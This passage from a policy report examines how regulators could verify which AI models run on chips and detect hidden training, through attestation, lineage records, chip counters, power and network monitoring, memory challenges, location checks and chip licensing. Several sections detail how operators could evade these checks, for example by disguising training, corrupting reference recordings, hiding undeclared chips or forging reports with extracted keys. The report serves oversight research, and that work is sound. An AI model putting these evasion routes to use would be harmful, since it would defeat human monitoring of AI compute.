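Anyone who has a chip's signing key, or who can certify new keys in the maker's name, can produce a valid report about any model without owning the chip. All the checks therefore depend on AMD, Intel and Nvidia keeping their keys safe and refusing to misuse them. That may be acceptable to an American regulator checking an American cloud company, but it is harder to accept between rival states. All three makers are American, so China would have little reason to believe reports from their chips about American data centres, and the United States would have the same doubts about Chinese chips.

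Cloud companies increasingly design their own AI chips, which creates a conflict of interest because a company that both makes the chip and runs the server certifies its own evidence. The Trusted Computing Group sees the separation between chip vendor and cloud operator as a protection against collusion. Gloria Z considers the need to trust makers' keys the biggest unsolved problem. She suggests using keys from several parties and chips with openly published designs, such as OpenTitan. Open designs would help outsiders look for flaws, but would not prove that a factory had followed the design.

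Physical access is a more immediate weakness. Engineers designed these environments mainly to protect a customer's data from other software on the machine, including software the cloud company controls. They relied on locked doors and cameras to stop people from tampering with the hardware. But when a regulator checks a company's own servers, the company controls access to the building and may have a reason to cheat.

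In 2025 and 2026, researchers with physical access to servers extracted secrets from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, including keys that can be used to forge attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to withstand such physical attacks. Duddu and colleagues likewise exclude physical attacks from KNOX's guarantees and say the guarantees would hold against such attacks only once manufacturers have added defences.

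A company could use one extracted key to sign false reports for many servers until the maker or the regulator found out and stopped accepting it. To reduce this risk, Meta accepts only processors on a list of its own machines, which helps against an outsider with a stolen key but not against the owner of a listed machine. A regulator could instead require sealed server cases, unannounced inspections or a data centre run by someone else, but these all cost more than software and need access to the site.

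### Harmless models that fail the check

A hash check can also reject a legitimate model, because ordinary changes to the weights alter the hash. If the hosting company quantises M to save memory, or a hospital trains it further on medical terms, a regulator using a list of approved hashes would reject the new version, even if it is as harmless as M.

Signed records of a model's lineage would help. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes these records by running the further training or quantisation inside a protected machine. The system hashes the original model, the new model, the training data and the settings, then signs the hashes together. Neither the weights nor the data have to leave the company.

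Suppose M's hash is A. The hospital trains M further and gets a model with the hash B, then quantises it and gets C. A regulator who finds C on the hospital's server can follow two records back to the approved model:

| Record | Original | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (approved) | Further training on medical data | B |
| 2 | B | Quantisation to 4 bits | C |

The chain breaks if a record is missing or if the model produced in one record does not match the starting model in the next. Unlike the tests for shared descent, these records show which model came from which. They also specify the training settings and data. From the settings and the amount of data, a regulator could estimate how much further training took place, which was needed to apply the American rule of 2025 and can't be measured with a fingerprint.

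The training data is difficult to hash because it can be too large for the protected machine's memory, and training programs read it in random order, which would change an ordinary hash. PAL\*M therefore hashes each item with its position in the dataset and multiplies the results together, which gives the same answer in any order. The combined hash would change if someone altered an item or moved it to another item's position.

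This item-by-item hashing is slow. When Chantasantitam and colleagues calculated statistics for a large collection of books, it raised the running time from 332 to 577 minutes. Hashing the whole collection at once in memory took about three seconds. For common operations, they report that PAL\*M added less than 11 percent overhead. Like KNOX, PAL\*M assumes that nobody physically tampers with the hardware.

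A lineage record shows how someone made a derivative, not whether it is safe. The regulator still has to decide which changes to allow. It could, for instance, accept any quantisation of an approved model but ask to see the data behind any further training. A dataset's hash does not reveal its contents, so someone would have to inspect the data and confirm that it matches the hash. The millions of derivatives already made on ordinary machines have no lineage records. Their owners would have to remake them on a protected machine or rely on the weight tests.

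Attestation can also fail because of faulty equipment. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of failing a check by mistake, there will be about one false failure a day. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a single wrong signal could condemn hardware worth millions of dollars, and that a large AI cluster needs nearly all its parts working. A regulator would need a quick way to repeat the test before treating a failure as a breach.

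### Why the operator has to be willing

Attestation works well for an operator who wants to prove which model it is running. If a supplier attached a signed record to each answer, an American firm could check whether a service ran on a Chinese model, and could show the evidence to an auditor or a public body with a procurement ban. The supplier would have to reveal only the model's hash. A seller that passes off a cheap model as a famous one could not provide a valid record for the model it claims to run.

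A valid report covers only one protected environment. Gloria Z explains that an operator could start a second one on the same machine, load a different model and never request a report for it. The two environments are isolated from each other, so the first can't detect the second. A company with 100 servers could likewise submit valid reports for 99 of them. The regulator would have to find the remaining computation in some other way, such as by monitoring power use or network traffic. Cryptographic proofs have the same limit, since a proof about one answer gives no information about the answers the company gave to anyone else.

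A government could make reports compulsory for cloud companies and penalise those whose servers fail to produce one. It could go further and require chips that will not run a model without approval. But a private person at home or a foreign government does not have to send anyone a report.

The technology makes enforcement harder in one respect, because a protected machine hides its contents from the company that owns the hardware. If a customer rents one and loads a restricted model, the cloud company can't look inside to check. It can refuse to rent such machines to anyone who won't provide reports on what they run, but it would then have to audit its customers' software, and many of them chose a protected machine to keep that software private.

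## Detecting undeclared model use from computing activity

Attestation and cryptographic proofs cover only the work that an operator chooses to report. To find unreported model use, a regulator has to look for side effects such as rented chips, power use and network traffic. The number of side effects depends on how large a machine the model needs.

### The hardware floor

To run a model at a useful speed, GPUs need to hold its weights in their own memory, with some room to spare. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested nine Nvidia GPUs spanning the current range, from a laptop chip with 6 GB of memory to the B200, a data-centre chip with 192 GB. The size formula then gives the smallest suitable machine for each model.

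| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Smallest suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4 GB | Laptop with a 6 GB GPU |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16 GB | Desktop with a 32 GB GPU |
| Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | 200 GB | Two 141 GB data-centre GPUs |
| A model with one trillion parameters | 500 GB | One server with eight 80 GB GPUs |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | 1,400 GB | One server with eight 192 GB GPUs |

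None of these models needs a data centre to run. Even Kimi K3 fits on a single server, with 136 GB left for working memory. Such a server is very expensive and can draw more than 10 kilowatts, but an ordinary office building can supply that much power. Companies need data centres to train large models or to serve many customers at once. Someone who can accept slower output can use less hardware by keeping part of a model in a computer's ordinary memory.

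A person who runs a small model at home leaves almost nothing to monitor, and Rahman and Tajdari note that proposals for monitoring AI computing generally leave out consumer hardware. By contrast, someone who buys a server leaves a purchase record and a larger electricity bill, and someone who rents one has an account with a cloud company. The table lists what a regulator could learn from each kind of signal.

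| Signal | Who must cooperate | Is a model running? | Is it training? | Which model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Cloud company | No | A hint, from the size of the rental | No |
| Counters on the chip | Whoever controls the machine | A hint | Yes | Rarely |
| Current at the chip | Owner of the site | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power at the building | Owner of the site | No | Large runs only | No |
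| Traffic between servers | Owner of the site | No | Large runs only | No |
| Timed memory challenge | Operator | No | No | Only if declared |
| Recomputation | Operator | Only if declared | Only if declared | Only if declared |

### Cloud customer records

A cloud company knows who pays for each machine, which chips it contains and how long the customer keeps it. These records can show that a customer had enough memory to load Kimi K3, but not that they did.

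A customer can also split a large job between several cloud companies so that none of them sees all of it. Regulators could add up the rentals, but Rahman and Tajdari point out that this works only if each company can tell what kind of work its customers are doing.

The United States added customer identification to its chip controls in November 2026. It already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The Singapore company Megaspeed, for example, provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that export controls had not stopped foreign data centres from offering this service.

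Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule, which took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their use changes. Data centres that were serving such companies before the rule appeared have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

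The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. One eight-GPU server reaches 1 to 3 percent of the threshold, so a Chinese company could rent one abroad and run Kimi K3 without triggering the licence requirement.

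Overseas data centres that serve companies from these countries must identify their end users, according to WDBO's *Trump administration moves to restrict China from indirect access to AI technology* (2026), an Associated Press report. The rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners, as quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Chip exporters had already been asked, in guidance from June, to identify their customers' ultimate owners (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

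If these checks work, the records will show how many chips each company used, where and for how long. An investigator could compare the dates of a rental of several thousand chips with the date the customer released a new model, or question the customer's staff. But the records need not name any model, and a customer that resells computing power may not know what its customers run. And because the rule restricts access to chips, it does not cover an American firm that runs a Chinese model.

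An earlier American rule focused more closely on the model itself. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a warning sign in the January 2025 rule for cloud companies that helped certain foreign customers train models with controlled weights. The November rule formally ended the control by deleting the entry for those weights, 4E091.

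### Chip counters

Nvidia's GPUs record how busy they are, their memory and power use, and their temperature. Rahman and Tajdari read nine such counters once a second, which did not measurably slow the work. They used 1,404 recorded runs to build a classifier that detects whether a GPU is training a model. It was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work as training. At that rate, a cloud company with 10,000 GPUs, none of them training a model, would see about 300 flagged at any one check. A stricter cut-off would reduce these false alarms but miss more training.

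Training stands out because it takes about three times as much computing as running a model on the same text. Both pass the text forward through the network, but training also works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

An operator can try to hide training by slowing the chip, mixing the training with ordinary use or making it look like cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of such disguises over five rounds, improving the classifier after each. In the last round, the simulated evader could study the classifier's inner workings. The improved classifier then caught only 43 to 87 percent of disguises of a type it had not seen before. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it.

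These results are much less useful against someone who only runs a restricted model, because the classifier puts running a model in the same category as rendering a film. The memory counter might help, since a program that uses 1.4 TB could be running Kimi K3, but many programs reserve nearly all the available memory whatever the size of the model. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system, WAVE, that distinguishes families of running models with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. It uses more detailed counters, and reading them makes the workload take 13 to 54 times as long.

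A cloud company can read the basic counters without its customer's help, so it could start using this method now. But a suspect who owns the hardware can make the software report false values. Rahman and Tajdari say regulators would then need chips with tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and protected monitoring software.

### Power draw

A regulator can measure electric current from outside instead of trusting the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 GPU and took ten million readings a second. Using five seconds of readings, a classifier distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. The experiment used 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds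 of work.

The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the GPU's power draw while it updated the weights, a step limited by memory speed. The hardest disguise to detect mixed ordinary use with small updates to a LoRA-type adapter. The classifier detected it in 48 to 88 percent of cases, and adding a rule for the power dip raised this to at least 98 percent. The four disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

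This method can show that a GPU is running some model, but not which one. Other researchers have inferred a network's architecture from magnetic fields and similar emissions. The architecture would still be weak evidence of which model is running, because a restricted model usually shares it with related models that are lawful to use.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what a GPU will do, the regulator records the GPU's supply current during that work, and software later flags any current that differs from the recording. On one H200 running a small model, the software flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds. Because the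 software flags any departure from declared work, it might also detect the use of an undeclared model, but Kimpson tested only hidden training. Swapping a model for a derivative of the same size would probably change the current very little.

The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The operator can also corrupt the reference recordings. The software set its alarm level so that 5 percent of 340 reference windows lay above it. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the set, the software no longer caught training that ran alongside declared work. It still raised no alarms on honest work and caught undisguised training, so a simple check would not have revealed the problem.

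Installing sensors on every chip requires access to every server. A meter on a building's main supply is easier to install, but it measures only the combined power use of all the machines. Large training runs may still be visible in that total because thousands of GPUs calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. With two or more readings a second, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs at a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

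Only one of eight disguises worked well against the tracking software. It varied the amount of work in each training step very widely, which could hide training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the software still detected at least 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train a model equally well. All the power readings came from a simulation, so the method still needs to be tested in a real data centre. Other machines with a similar rhythm would also trigger the software. A service that answers customers' questions has no such rhythm, so the method cannot detect a model that is in use but not being trained.

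The same researchers also asked how much hidden work a power meter could rule out. The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the numbers themselves. Suppose an operator declares 100 operations, and an honest operation could cost anywhere from 2 to 3 units of energy. The regulator must accept a reading of up to 300 units. An operator who does the declared work for 200 has 100 units left for hidden work:

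hidden operations = (highest honest cost − lowest honest cost) × declared operations ÷ cost of a hidden operation

If each hidden operation uses 1 unit of energy, the operator can hide 100 of them. Uncertainty about cooling and idle power allows slightly more, as long as the machine has time to run them.

Using measurements from Nvidia's older A100 GPUs, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that, in the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format. One actual schedule of work hid at least 41 percent of declared capacity. The worst-case figure fell to 5.9 percent when the regulator could rerun the declared work and impose the strictest conditions the researchers considered.

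### Network traffic

GPUs that train a model together exchange large amounts of data. If several servers train a model with 70 billion parameters, they may have to share 140 GB of updates, at 16 bits per weight, after every step. This would take about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second, so large training runs need very fast links. A regulator with access to the site could monitor those links, or limit their speed so that separate groups of servers could not train together.

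Running a model requires far less communication than training one. Kimi K3 fits on one server, and a 4-kilobyte answer looks like any other small message.

Gloria Z points out that a cable's capacity physically limits how much data can pass through it. A link of 10 megabits per second could carry about 300 such answers a second but would need 13 days to transfer Kimi K3 at 4 bits. A slow link could therefore make it hard to move an undeclared model into or out of a monitored site, unless someone carried it on a disk.

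### Timed memory challenges

A GPU can't store two things in the same memory at once, so a regulator could fill the spare memory with other data and leave no room for an undeclared model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a way to check that the data stays in place. The operator first stores an agreed block of data in the GPU's fast memory. At a random moment, the regulator sends a challenge that requires the GPU to compute many hashes from this block. The hashes depend on a key, so the operator can't compute them in advance.

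If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. An H200 reads its own memory at about 4,800 GB a second but receives data from the rest of the server at about 64 GB a second. Reading a 100 GB block would therefore take about 0.02 seconds from its own memory and 1.6 seconds from outside. Hashing also takes time, but the delay could still reveal that the block had moved.

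The block could also consist of a declared model's weights. A correct and prompt answer would then show that the weights were in the GPU's memory, but not that the GPU was using them. The test can't uncover a secret copy of a restricted model, because an operator hiding one can answer as if he did not have it.

Filling the memory also has limits. A GPU needs some free memory for its declared work, and a small language model could fit in that space because it needs only 4 GB. An operator could also forward the challenge to a spare GPU that holds the block, so the regulator would have to challenge all the GPUs on a site at the same moment. The test would miss any GPUs that the regulator does not know about.

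### Recomputing declared work

A regulator can check an operator's declarations by repeating some of the work. The operator keeps a record of each input and answer, and the regulator picks some at random and runs the inputs through the declared model. If 1 percent of the records are false and the regulator checks 500, the chance of missing all the false ones is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066, or about 1 in 150

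Repeating the computation confirms which model produced the recorded answers. Rounding differences can make even accurately recorded answers fail to match, so the regulator must either use exactly the same software and settings or allow small differences. Training is harder to check because each step depends on all the earlier ones. The operator would have to save copies of the model during training so that the regulator could repeat short stretches of it.

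The regulator also needs the weights and the customers' questions, which a company or foreign government may refuse to hand over. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose monitoring hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected, where checks could run without revealing secrets. They judge that countries can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after about five years of serious effort.

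Recomputation cannot detect work that the operator left out of the records. It does make power metering more useful, because the regulator learns how much energy the declared work should take. This is partly why the limit on hidden work in Kimpson and colleagues' calculation could fall as low as 5.9 percent.

### Hidden capacity

Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and leaves 1 percent of them undeclared. Training a model with 10²⁴ operations on the hidden chips would take

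10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

That is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens, at six operations per parameter per token. Training rarely reaches much more than 40 percent of a chip's peak speed, and at that speed the run would take about 290 days. Reaching the American rule's old threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take 100 times as long.

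The times in the next table come from applying Kimpson and colleagues' limits on hidden work to the same 10,000 chips at peak speed. They are only a rough guide, because the limits were measured on a different GPU and the fast number formats behind the largest figure suit running a model better than training one.

| Hidden share of capacity | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
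| 1% (undeclared chips) | 116 days | 32 years |
| 5.9% (power meter with the strictest conditions) | 20 days | 5.4 years |
| 41% (demonstrated schedule) | 2.8 days | 282 days |
| 116% (power meter alone, worst case) | 1 day | 100 days |

Monitoring can make it very slow to train one of the largest models in secret, provided the regulator knows about nearly all the operator's chips. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so monitoring would have to cover small sites too.

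Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. A 1,000-token answer from a model with 70 billion parameters needs 2 × 70 billion × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 0.14 seconds on one chip at peak speed. At that speed, the 100 hidden chips could generate about 62 million such answers a day. Memory speed usually keeps text generation far below a chip's peak, but at a tenth of peak speed the chips could still generate about six million. An operator who wanted only one copy of Kimi K3 for his own staff could hide eight suitable chips, or 0.08 percent of the total.

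Making a derivative can take even less computing power. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 5 million extra tokens needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which one such chip could perform in under four minutes at peak speed. A home GPU would be slower but could still finish a small job like this in an evening. Storing the result on a disk takes no computing power.

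## Chips that refuse unapproved models or locations

Monitoring usually reveals a breach only after it has begun. A chip could prevent a breach by blocking forbidden models, or by shutting down when its licence expires or it leaves an approved country. All such designs have to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, who keeps the chip on site and can take it apart.

### Approved lists

A 2026 proposal would apply the idea of website certificates to AI models. When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks for a certificate signed by a trusted authority and warns the user if there is none. A GPU would similarly require a certificate before loading a model's weights. Presumably the authority would examine the model and sign the hash of its file. The chip's software would then hash the weights as they arrived and check for a matching signature.

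The proposal would put this check into CUDA, the software through which programs use Nvidia's GPUs. New GPUs tend to need a recent version of CUDA, so their owners couldn't escape the check by keeping an old version. But CUDA runs on the owner's computer, where a skilled programmer can alter it. The check would be safer in firmware, because Nvidia's recent GPUs accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

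Wherever the check is done, the GPU cannot reliably detect when a program is loading a model. It receives blocks of numbers and instructions to multiply them, and it receives much the same when running a weather forecast. A user could therefore load forbidden weights and declare them as something else. The chip could prevent this only by refusing every program without a certificate, much as an iPhone refuses apps without an approved signature. Scientists who write their own GPU programs would then need approval for each new version.

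Most website certificates confirm only who controls a web address, which a computer can check in seconds. The proposal acknowledges that no comparable test exists for whether a model is safe. It suggests instead certifying that the weights are the developer's originals, on the assumption that most developers build in reasonable safeguards. This would block derivatives trained not to refuse harmful requests, but also all other derivatives. The rule could cover only dangerously powerful models, so that researchers could still run modified versions of weaker ones. However, the chip would then have to recognise which models are powerful, and the size of the weights is only a rough guide.

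### A watermark check on the device

AttestLLM, the system by Zhang and colleagues that marks a model's weights, allows a device to run only one approved model. It is meant for makers of phones and similar devices who install their own model and don't want a reseller to replace it. Each device has its own signature, which the maker hides in the model's layers.

The model runs in ordinary memory because the protected area is too small for it. After every 100 tokens, a timer in the protected area triggers a check. Protected software picks a few layers at random, copies them into the protected area, feeds each one a secret input and reads out the mark. The device resets if a single bit is wrong and halts the program if the layers don't arrive in time. A hypervisor, a program that supervises the operating system, monitors the memory holding the weights so that nobody can submit the marked model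 for checking while running another.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, each at 4 and 8 bits per weight. All 12 marked versions passed and all 12 unmarked ones failed. The checks slowed the models by 8 to 9 percent on average, whereas running a whole model inside the protected area made each token take about six to seven times as long. The unmarked versions matched 56 to 81 percent of the signature's bits. Random bits would match about half, so an estimate that assumes random matching understates the chance of a false match here, which makes it important to require a perfect match.

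Someone might replace only some of the layers and hope that the check picks others. The chance of escaping is

chance = (C(L − t, k) ÷ C(L, k))ʳ

L is the number of layers, t the number replaced, k the number examined in each check and r the number of checks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, AttestLLM examines four layers per check and makes ten checks in a conversation of 1,000 tokens.

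| Layers replaced | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 4 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 12 | 18% | 1 in 27 million |
| 36 | 0 | 0 |

A completely different model fails at once, but a change to one layer can survive a short conversation.

The check can't separate harmless changes from harmful ones. When the researchers further trained every layer of a marked Llama model, every layer failed the check. It therefore suits a device meant to run exactly one model, but would be useless on a GPU that people buy to run many. The design also assumes that the attacker can't alter the operating system. That assumption can hold on a phone built to start only its maker's software, but server owners normally install their own.

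### A separate guarantee processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would enforce rules on data-centre chips. In the design that James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues described in 2025, a second, smaller "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip and monitors its use. A sealed enclosure protects both from tampering. In the version the designers examine most closely, the guarantee processor can directly access the data going into and out of the AI chip, so it can block work that breaks a rule.

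Suppose a rule forbids training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without permission. Each guarantee processor could count its own chip's operations, exchange signed totals with the others in the cluster and stop the work at the limit. This would record the operation count, which nobody can later read from the weight file. It would also be harder to evade than an approved list in CUDA, because the guarantee processor monitors the calculation directly and doesn't run on the owner's operating system. It would still need a reliable way to recognise training, and disguised training has evaded some of the classifiers that use chip counters or electric current.

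The rules are software, so an authority could change them with a signed update after the chips are sold. Under an international agreement, a change might need signatures from several governments. The designers also want the whole design to be open source, so that buyers and foreign states can inspect it for hidden functions. Even so, anyone who controls enough signing keys could order every chip to stop.

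Petrie and colleagues thought flexHEG could be in use by 2027. Their simplest option changes only the firmware, so it could work on existing chips, but it protects less against physical tampering. The stronger versions need new hardware that can't be added to chips already in use.

### Licences that run out

A chip can enforce a licence by limiting how much computation it does, without recognising any model. In 2024 Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, published a design for this called offline licensing. A regulator signs a licence that specifies one chip and an amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, confirms that it hasn't used the licence before and adds the amount to a counter. The counter falls as the chip works, and the chip stops when the counter reaches zero. The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can bring the licence on a memory stick.

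To do this safely, the chip must accept only signed firmware, block a return to older versions and keep the counter's value when the power is off. Petrie thought, based on public documentation, that Nvidia's H100 already had these features, so a firmware update might be enough. Someone with physical access could still attack the chip, but he expected such an attack to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

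A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would use up a licence for 10²¹ operations in about 11.6 days at full speed. A licence could instead expire on a set date, but then the chip would need a clock that its owner can't turn back. Either kind would help against smuggling. If every licence lasted 30 days and the regulator refused to renew licences for missing chips, those chips would stop working within a month.

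Licences are much weaker against someone who only runs a restricted model. The same 10²¹ operations allow a model with 70 billion parameters to produce about seven million 1,000-token answers. An allowance small enough to prevent this would also make the chip useless for lawful work. The regulator could require owners to declare their models before each renewal, but the chip could not check the declaration.

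### Timed location checks

Before renewing a licence, a regulator would want to know that the chip is still where it should be. Satellite positioning is a poor way to find out, because the signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The usual proposal is to time a signal instead. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so

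greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia. A "landmark" server in Kuala Lumpur sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number and returns it. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km and can't be in China. From Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer, because the signal can't travel faster than light.

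A slow reply is weaker evidence than a fast one, because cable detours and busy equipment can make a chip in the right building look distant. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, and using several landmarks narrows down where the chip could be. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

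The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It recommends timed checks run from a central system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It rates timed checks as more robust than video inspections, inventory software or asking owners to mail in their chips, and as cheaper than physical inspections as the number of chips grows. One body would track where every chip should be, even after resale, and a certified third party would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

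CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". An earlier study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that setting up a purely software-based system and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. CSET's system would presumably cost more because it also needs inspectors. At best it could place a chip to within about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance adds only a third of a millisecond to the round trip, so the check can't reliably distinguish between nearby data centres.

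CSET concludes that timed checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that they have significant shortcomings which policymakers have largely overlooked. If someone extracted the signing key from a smuggled chip, a decoy near the landmark could use it to answer in the chip's place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each GPU by its physical peculiarities instead of a stored key. Its method identified up to 100 percent of GPUs correctly, but only in small tests. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet, so the check is useful only if failing to respond leads to an inspection or an expired licence.

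A successful check shows where a chip is, but not what it is running or for whom. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The timed reply would be the same in either case, and it would not change if the GPU ran Kimi K3 instead of an approved model. Location checks can help enforce chip controls, which makes it harder for a banned buyer to run models at scale, but they can't enforce a ban on a particular model.

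### The Chip Security Act

American policymakers want these checks mainly because of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export, and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination, using methods feasible at the time.

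Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits at the customer's site would count as a mechanism, so it need not be electronic, and that the Commerce Department decides which method to use. Rehman wants the inspections to be random because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out before they arrive.

The Act therefore concerns chips that report, or that an inspector can count, and doesn't require chips that refuse unapproved models or locations. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill, quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that might hinder the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing means disabling a chip outside a set area.) The quoted words mean only that nobody has to install such a mechanism, although the group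 says the bill forbids them.

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that, by 9 December 2026, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Act and Congress was on track to pass the measure within days. A few days earlier, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the Act would make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring. If so, an exporter might be able to comply without any timed signal.

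On 30 November, Nvidia said that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs must use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for proving where a chip is. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Fleet Intelligence uses data from the servers and the delay of their signals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has given no starting date and hasn't said what happens to a company that declines.

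### Certifying models and their derivatives

If a chip runs only approved models, someone has to approve them, and who should do so depends on the aim. If the aim is to stop people from altering models, each developer could sign its own. But then the Chinese developer Moonshot could sign Kimi K3, and the chip would run it. A government that wants to exclude Chinese models has to choose the signers itself. If the US government did this, a French hospital might need its permission to run a French model, because American companies sell their chips worldwide.

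The chip could accept certificates from several countries, as browsers do, but then one careless or compromised authority could let a forbidden model run. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch web certificate authority DigiNotar issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google, and browser makers had to stop trusting the company altogether.

Derivatives add to the work of approving models. If a hub receives 300,000 new LoRAs a month and an examiner spends ten minutes on each, reviewing them takes 50,000 hours a month, which requires about 310 full-time staff. Signed lineage records could let the authority approve some new derivatives automatically, but they wouldn't help with the millions that already exist.

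Training poses a different difficulty because a model's weights change at every step, so nobody can certify them in advance. If the chip made an exception for training, an owner could start a "training run" on a forbidden model, set the size of each update to zero and read the answers, since training also passes text through the model. The authority would therefore have to certify training programs as well as models.

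A list of forbidden models would avoid most of this, because everything else would run freely. But if the list identifies models by their hashes, a competent programmer can evade it by reordering a model's units. The chip could test for shared descent instead, but some of the quickest tests take up to 30 seconds per comparison on a graphics card, so checking a new model against 100 forbidden ones could take 50 minutes. Such a test would also block a great deal of lawful work, because it would flag lawful models that share an ancestor with a forbidden one.

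### Chips without the lock

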